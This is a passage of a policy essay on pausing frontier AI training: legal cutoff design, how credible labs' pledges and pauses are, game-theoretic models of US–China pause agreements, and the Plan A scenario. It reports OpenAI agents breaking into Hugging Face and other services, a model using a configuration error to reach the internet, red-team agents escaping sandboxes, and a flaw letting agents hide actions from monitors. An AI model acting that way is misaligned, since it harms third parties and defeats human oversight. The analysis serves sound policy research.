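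But a halt on short notice would be easy to evade if inspectors had not yet registered the chips. A government could build the register before announcing a date, though laboratories would guess what it was for.

The building ban around Lake Tahoe stopped owners from building while planners wrote permanent rules. A cap on training runs between the announcement and the cutoff would work the same way, but Congress would need to pass it quickly, since a long public debate would give laboratories as much warning as a distant cutoff date.

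A law that exempted only models whose training began before the announcement could still reward late training, because a laboratory might keep training an old model and claim it was the same run. The exemption would therefore need to cover only the model as it stood on the announcement date, and the laboratory would have to deposit a record of the model's weights with an inspector to prove what it had then. The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for training that was legal at the time, but Congress could still forbid companies to use the resulting model after the cutoff.

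When Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, it also taxed stocks that dealers already held for sale, which made buying early less profitable. Chip controls usually encourage early buying, because a company that imports chips before the rule begins can use them for as long as they work.

**Protection for those who hold back.** From 1995, the Fish and Wildlife Service offered landowners "safe harbor" agreements. Owners promised to protect the woodpeckers already on their land, and the government promised not to restrict the land further if more arrived. The government had also halved the area of old pines that owners had to keep for each colony. In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of pre-emptive cutting in the 1990s. They did not establish that the new policies were the reason, but one would expect this result if owners no longer feared that more woodpeckers would bring more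 restrictions.

A laboratory instead fears that a rival will finish a better model just before the deadline. A government could promise that if a laboratory postponed a training run, no competitor would keep a model trained in the meantime. The laboratory would then have less to lose by waiting, as long as it believed the government would take competitors' models away.

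## Whether the laboratories' own pauses and pledges have been credible

Laboratories have sometimes paused or postponed training without assurance that a government would stop their rivals. OpenAI halted part of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model until January 2027. But Anthropic also withdrew a broader promise, made in 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

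Four tests help to judge such a pledge: whether the laboratory gave something up for it, whether outsiders could check it, whether it was hard to reverse, and whether the laboratory kept to it while competitors carried on. A pledge need not pass all four. A pause that requires a large sacrifice is some evidence of intent, even if the company could end it tomorrow. A pause is very weak evidence if the company gives up little and nobody can check it.

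| Pledge or pause | When | What it covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 to February 2026 | Training or releasing models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic withdrew it |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Over by 18 August, except for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI resumed after repairs |
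| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September 2026 | Release of one model | OpenAI dropped the planned October launch |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Still running in early December |

### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and share what they learned about safety. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how the tests would affect a decision to release a model. A company could arguably release a model despite finding a danger and still keep its commitments.

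Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on a detailed rubric for the eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was about half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. A zero might mean that a company had poor security or that it had published nothing about it, and companies have decent reasons to keep security arrangements private. So the scores are better evidence of what outsiders could check than of what the companies did.

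The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 come closer to a promise to halt. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company wrote its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve resulting policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every rival's policy would have scored only 52 percent.

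That study grades written policies, and a company with a vague policy might still behave well. But nearly all the companies failed to specify what capability would make them stop development, so an outsider could not tell when the Seoul promise required them to stop.

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, looks at what the companies do. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes its findings up to early 2026:

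- In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and its score on a reasoning test was 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy requires new safety evaluations after a material improvement. Google first answered that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had carried out more. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which suggests that users had already been using a new model.
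- Also in February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. Its policy appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure.

None of the companies admitted a breach, and each relied on its own interpretation of its rule. Some of those interpretations may be fair, and the Midas Project is a critic of the industry, but Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that OpenAI's wording was clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the argument before the model went on sale. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. When Gallagher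 wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour.

A specific number does little to make a pledge credible if outsiders cannot check whether the laboratory is meeting it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence over four years. It disbanded the team responsible for that research in May 2024, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share.

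### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the most demanding of these policies. It sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. A model at the third level, for example, could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make a biological weapon. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

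The policy did affect at least one decision. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people build such weapons. He was raising money at a valuation of more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to launch their own models. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, he delayed the release for almost a week of tests. The tests showed that the model was less capable than his staff had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision "painful".

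Delaying a release by a week under commercial pressure is a real sacrifice, though a small one. Anthropic does not appear to have ever had to stop a training run because of the promise.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the policy without the promise. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and gave a different reason for the change. He wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have required a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

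His argument deserves more attention than Kaplan's, since it would hold even for a company that cared only about safety. If a rule is so burdensome that the people who apply it are tempted to misread their own tests, a weaker rule whose tests are read honestly may be safer. But dropping the promise is also a textbook case of time inconsistency. The promise required almost nothing of Anthropic in 2023, when no model was near the thresholds, and the company dropped it as models approached them. Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

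Reversing the promise was also easy. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic had no legal duty to keep the most important one when it deleted it. In Schelling's terms, the company had avoided committing itself. A more charitable view is that lawyers routinely put as little as they can into any document a court might enforce, whatever their client's intentions.

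The condition that replaced the promise is also weak. Anthropic itself would judge whether it had a significant lead, and Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition might seldom apply. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for a company without a lead.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, both followed a failure of its own. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), also broke into four other services. At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

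The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August. It describes three separate halts:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
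- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller ones to test the safeguards.

Pretraining is not on the list, and the smaller runs continued. OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. It quantified only the extra compute used by a permanent new monitoring system, which is roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored. The system looks for signs of unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If it flags a possible serious breach, on-call staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out the breach within 30 minutes.

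OpenAI's two-week halt was already over when the public learned the details. The August statement was therefore more a report than a promise, and nobody outside the company could have held OpenAI to it. The largest run began on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, and OpenAI started offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. OpenAI's original schedule is not public, so Astra may have been a few weeks late or not late at all.

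The halt also ended before the problem was solved. On 20 September, less than a month after the largest run began, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

### OpenAI's pause in September

This time OpenAI stopped more, saying it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, according to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They used these flaws and mistakes to escape from closed environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet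 while hiding from the monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which explains the new offline environment, did not appear until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) treats that day's disclosure as the news that training had restarted. If so, for about three weeks the public had reason to think the pause was still on, and only people inside the company knew it had ended.

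METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, got a partial look at OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had resumed work three weeks before the report, so it evidently did not require independent confirmation of the repairs before restarting.

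OpenAI's two pauses are decent evidence that it will stop after an accident, for as long as repairs take, but almost no evidence about whether it would stop before one. They can be read as restraint, since OpenAI stopped valuable work during a competitive race and the second pause was broader than the first. However, a company whose agents have just broken into other companies' computers has strong reasons to stop that have little to do with pacing, such as lawsuits and regulators. Similarly, a car maker that halts a production line after its cars' brakes fail is behaving responsibly, but we learn little from this about whether it would build fewer cars to reduce traffic deaths.

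The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October launch after its own researchers raised concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, and OpenAI gave up the income from a model it had already paid to build. It may have lost less than it seems, because businesses would hesitate to buy an agent that exceeded its instructions, and OpenAI could still sell the earlier Astra and use the new one in its own research.

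In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research and internal use as well as for release. This is a more lasting change than either pause, though OpenAI can rewrite this document too.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided not to train its next generation of models until its security and alignment improved. If his account is right, no accident prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

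Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei described the setbacks as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, according to the same report.

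Some of what Anthropic has committed is fairly concrete. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the more than 100 people now moving to safety and security work include some of the company's senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security flaws and begun replacing outside software with its own. But much of this would benefit the company anyway, because a company whose main assets are its weights and training methods would want to protect them from theft even if it had no interest in safety.

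The delay covers only the pretraining of one model, so Anthropic can still run reinforcement learning on its existing models and experiment at a smaller scale. The 14-day rule, which keeps a new frontier model out of research on its successors, exempts safety work. Anthropic would presumably decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which projects count as safety. Safety work is not easy to separate from product work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

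Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed these points within hours, in the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. A third thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for a minor gain, and would be tempted to fake a pause only when superintelligence was months away. This last argument is not very reassuring, because a pause would matter most at that point.

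Outsiders cannot easily dismiss Archimedes' suspicion, because the public appears to have only Anthropic's word that a run was due to start in November. METR could probably check this, since it has already reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast its models are improving. But Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

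Anthropic's stock market listing makes its account of the November run more believable than it would have been a year earlier, because shareholders could sue if the run turned out to be an invention. The company sold $81 billion of shares and began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay appeared. The prospectus had already mentioned the delay, which weakens any suspicion that he held the news back until the money was safe. The listing does much less to make a future pause credible, because Anthropic has not promised investors that it will wait beyond January.

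### What a six-week delay costs

Gan's model of risk ceilings contains a simple result that helps here. In its scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to capability research. Suppose the laboratory stops that research entirely for *d* months. When it restarts, it can follow its old path exactly, at the old speed, with this share of its compute:

50% × 2^(−*d*/6)

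In six weeks, the laboratory's total chip supply has grown by about 17 percent, so roughly 43 percent of the new supply equals 50 percent of the old one. Gan calls this the replay identity. The difference, about 7 percent of the new supply, is free for safety research or customers.

The laboratory still reaches every milestone six weeks late. It could put the full 50 percent back into capability research to try to catch up. If, as Gan assumes, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, the lag would still be about three weeks a year after the halt began.

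The effect of a six-week halt depends on how close the rivals are. If "a few months" between American laboratories means three, a full six-week halt would use up nearly half of the leader's margin. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and the same halt would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead.

In Gan's other model, of three laboratories in a race, a laboratory that alone delays by a month loses about 2.75 percent of its expected earnings, so a six-week delay would lose it nearly 4 percent. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. If that figure reflects what investors expect the company to earn, 4 percent is about $50 billion.

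But this treats the delay as a complete stop, and Anthropic has postponed only one run. Lifland estimated that such a postponement sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or slightly more. If Anthropic's commercial position slips by the same amount, the cost falls to about $3 billion. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the race model uses invented inputs and a stock price reflects many other things. Still, the gap between them shows that the estimate depends almost entirely on how much useful research continues during the delay, which is what outsiders know least about.

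The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if purchases by index funds explain much of the rise, it makes it harder to argue that shareholders saw the delay as a heavy sacrifice.

### Whether rivals waited

Google did not. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents, Freedom Bunker reports. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei most wants to slow.

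Meta and xAI also kept releasing models while OpenAI dealt with the July attack. The Hindustan Times reported that Meta published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August, and 9to5Mac reported that Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

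OpenAI had resumed training before the first Gemini 4 model appeared, so its pauses were never tested by that competition. Anthropic announced its delay after Google's four releases and has kept to it so far despite the competition, which counts in its favour. It began holding back alone nine months after dropping its 2023 promise on the ground that it could not do so. Its longest announced delay to training came when no pledge required one. Anthropic seems willing to give up some of its lead when it chooses to, but unwilling to be bound by a rule written in advance. That unwillingness matters more to a government or competitor trying to predict what Anthropic will do next year.

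Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, suggests that the delay hurt Anthropic less than it once would have. OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems in the autumn, and he thinks Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. If he is right, Anthropic gave up little by waiting, and it might not wait again in a closer race.

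The planned January start should help to separate the two readings. If Anthropic's safeguards were not ready and it postponed the run again while Google pulled ahead, the delay would be expensive and hard to explain as positioning. If the run began on time, outsiders would learn little unless Anthropic disclosed its higher standard and an evaluator confirmed that the company had met it. If Anthropic released a much more capable model early in 2027 that had finished pretraining before November, that would support Archimedes, because the delay would have fallen between two runs, when Anthropic had little to lose by stopping.

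## Whether a rival country would stop too

An American law could halt training at both Google and Anthropic, but not at Chinese laboratories. If the United States halted frontier training alone, Chinese laboratories could continue and take the lead, and the world might get the same dangerous models slightly later from a different country. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones. Chinese officials could make much the same argument for continuing while the Americans train.

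The strength of this objection depends on how quickly China would catch up with a country that had stopped, and on whether China would agree to stop too.

### How far behind China is

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both may be right, since seven months is a long time in AI but short compared with some proposed pauses.

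Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The gap in chips may be wider. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, although he was defending his government's export limits at the time. Chips would matter more if the United States stopped, because Chinese laboratories can now save compute by learning from American models and methods, and they would have less left to learn as they caught up.

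### How long a leader could stop alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

In the simplest version, *G* is the gap in capability when the leader stops, *a* is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower catches up after this many months:

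ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops, *δG*/*a* is 4. For a follower that has kept pace six months behind, *δ* is about 13 percent a month, and catching up takes about 12 months. If the follower had kept the same pace without diffusion, catching up would take only six.

Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to find how much diffusion they imply. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured the real share. In the simple version, it would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag.

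If the United States does lead by 12 months, it could stop alone for up to a year without falling behind. It would probably then pull ahead again, because at equal capability the follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if the two countries race, 29 percent if the leader pauses for a year while continuing safety research, and 27 percent if both pause for a year. The objection therefore looks fairly weak against a pause of a few months and much stronger against one of several years.

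But the 29 percent figure is based on the assumption that the danger from both countries' AI ends when either country finishes the period that Gan models, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 99 percent in a race and still 94 percent if the leader pauses.

Slowing down can also backfire if only one country does it. Gan found that the best common rule for three competing laboratories leaves 0.06 percent of their compute for capability research. Under that rule, a foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent if Gan ignores the follower, but it raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent when Gan includes a racing follower. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is most capable and most dangerous,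 which lets a less careful follower catch up.

Gan also tests a rule that makes researchers use an older AI model. The rule raises the total risk to 87 percent. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is similar but not the same, so the 87 percent figure does not apply to it. A waiting period could still have the same weakness if it delayed the leader mainly near the end.

A government could gain time by slowing the follower. Halving diffusion, for example through better security for algorithmic secrets, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, lengthens it only to 13.3. The security measures and export controls that Amodei supports therefore have a purpose beyond winning the race, since a longer lead would leave more room to slow down.

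### Plan A

A pause of several years would need China's agreement. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a plan for such a pause, called Plan A. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. The group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

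The 2035 date seems to be an estimate of when AI will reach the chosen level under the agreement, so Plan A is closer to a conditional promise than a fixed cutoff date. It would also have to last through several elections. The American president who takes office in January 2029 would probably sign the agreement, the winner of the 2032 election would have to start the pause, and the winner of the 2036 election would have to maintain it.

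The plan includes a restart because a permanent pause might not last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that such a pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the two countries were worse. A longer pause would also make it more likely that somebody secretly built superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each government would regulate its own companies. Both governments would declare their compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, much as in the MIRI treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, companies could train models only at audited sites, which would have to hold at least 98.5 percent of all chips. Auditors would also work in the chip factories.

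The two countries would also open their AI research to each other. A laboratory that had made secret progress would then have to hide its researchers' work as well as its chips. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let both countries take time on safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

### How long an agreement could last

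Gan models whether two countries would keep paying for the inspections that an agreement to stop requires. Both stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep installing chips, and if compute doubles every six months, each has 16 times as much after two years. A follower that started cheating at that point would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

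Gan assigns values to what each country could get. It receives 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. Where *p* is the chance of being caught in time, a country does at least as well by complying if:

2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 0.32

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need more resources to keep that chance at 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 more from the agreement than from racing, so it will not spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

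| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

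Even before then, a 32 percent chance of detection means cheating would succeed 68 percent of the time. The monitoring deters a country that decides by the average result, but it would not reassure a government that thought a single successful violation could be fatal. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what the agreement is worth to them.

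The 18.9 months change considerably with the terms:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until at least month 31.8. Gan's model stops there because the pause is due to end at month 36, before a cheating follower could catch up.
- If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.
- If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation fails after month 10.9.
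- If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation can last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to each of them.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Planning a longer pause does not change the 18.9-month limit, because the follower's catch-up time falls just as quickly. A rough extrapolation from Gan's figures suggests that even if monitoring cost half as much, cooperation in a pause that long would fail after about three years.

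The most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips. If both countries froze their compute when the pause began, the follower's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months, according to Gan's equations, instead of shrinking. That is longer than the original 12 months because a cheating follower could not add chips while it caught up. Plan A's auditors in the chip factories could help enforce the freeze, which would also have to cover replacements for old chips. Better algorithms developed in secret could still shorten the catch-up time.

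Plan A's open research might make cheating easier to notice, but it might also help the follower catch up, and Gan finds that agreements between similar countries are harder to sustain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start without cheaper monitoring. If the two were equal in both compute and capability, and a country needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation would fail after month 12.4.

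Plan A would also leave up to 1.5 percent of chips outside audited sites. The follower in Gan's model does its own research with the equivalent of 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A government that gathered most of the unaudited chips in one secret project might have nearly enough compute to catch up. But owners would more likely have scattered the chips across many small sites, making them much less useful for a large training run.

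### What the 18.9 months depend on

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, without evidence from real governments. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and counts being overtaken during the pause as a defeat. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower cheats from the start and overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have gained nothing by cheating.

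The leader could cheat too. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but growing compute would also help a cheating leader. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

Gan's main calculation also uses lower risks than the 80 percent in the simulated race. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let a cheating follower win than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower would know this, so inspections could not deter it. After 6.1 months, safety research would have reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to resume the race believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much, so cooperation would be possible only between those dates. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead, the countries would gain less from an agreement,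 and it would fail almost immediately.

The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast for a real treaty. The more useful result is that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate. This holds in every version of the model where cheating takes time to pay off. Gan also finds that racing remains stable even when cooperation is possible, because each country will race if it expects the other to cheat, so an agreement needs trust as well as inspectors.

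Plan A's pause also begins later than the one in Gan's example, when AI reaches the level of top human experts rather than when it can automate machine learning engineering. In Gan's model, expert-level AI makes research ten times as productive with the same compute, so a country that cheated during Plan A's pause might need even less time.

### How a government could make its restraint believable

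Inspectors can report what a country is doing now, but its rival also needs to know whether that country will still comply in three years. Patell and Guest write about restraint in using powerful AI, but many of their points also apply to halting training.

A government probably can't convince rivals of its restraint by paying a cost that it would bear whatever it did later. An aggressive government would gain more than a restrained one from winning its rivals' trust, so it would be at least as willing to pay. For example, a government that closed an expensive data centre as part of a training halt might only be trying to gain time for a secret one.

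A penalty is more useful if it falls only on a government that breaks its promise, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary if the country benefited. Other governments could refuse to make future deals with a country that broke its promise, but a country with overwhelmingly powerful AI might not need those deals.

Patell and Guest also suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country as a deposit and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Chips would make a particularly good deposit for a halt because a country needs them to cheat, a point reflected in the MIRI draft's withdrawal rules. But if the agreement returned the chips on a fixed date, a government could wait until then to cheat. A strong enough country might also take them back by force.

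Another option is an automatic penalty. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a country reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions returned after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A training agreement could similarly lift chip restrictions and restore them automatically after a reported breach, but this would have little effect on a country that could make its own chips.

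A government could go further and give up the ability to break its promise. Patell and Guest discuss building AI systems that cannot or will not help to attack other countries. Rivals would have to confirm that the known systems had this limit and that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking much of the compute in the United States. Developers also do not know how to make a model refuse reliably, and a model that helped with ordinary science could still contribute to new weapons. If the government halted training instead, rivals would not have to check new models, but they would still have to look for secret ones.

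Patell and Guest think that reassurance may be easier in practice because rivals are uncertain how powerful AI will become and what the United States would do with it. China might accept a promise that seemed likely to hold until its own laboratories caught up, rather than require a permanent guarantee. American officials would find the prospect of China catching up less reassuring.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

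In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

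The warning channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. China's state news agency reported Xi's words more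 generally, as a call to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

None of this limits training. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Frudd reports that Trump said after the summit he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A long halt to frontier training could easily cost that much.

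McGuire suspects the modest September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, though he thinks talking could build confidence. The incident channel could eventually carry notices of large training runs, which MIRI proposes as an early step, but neither government appears to have suggested this. The Straits Times reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
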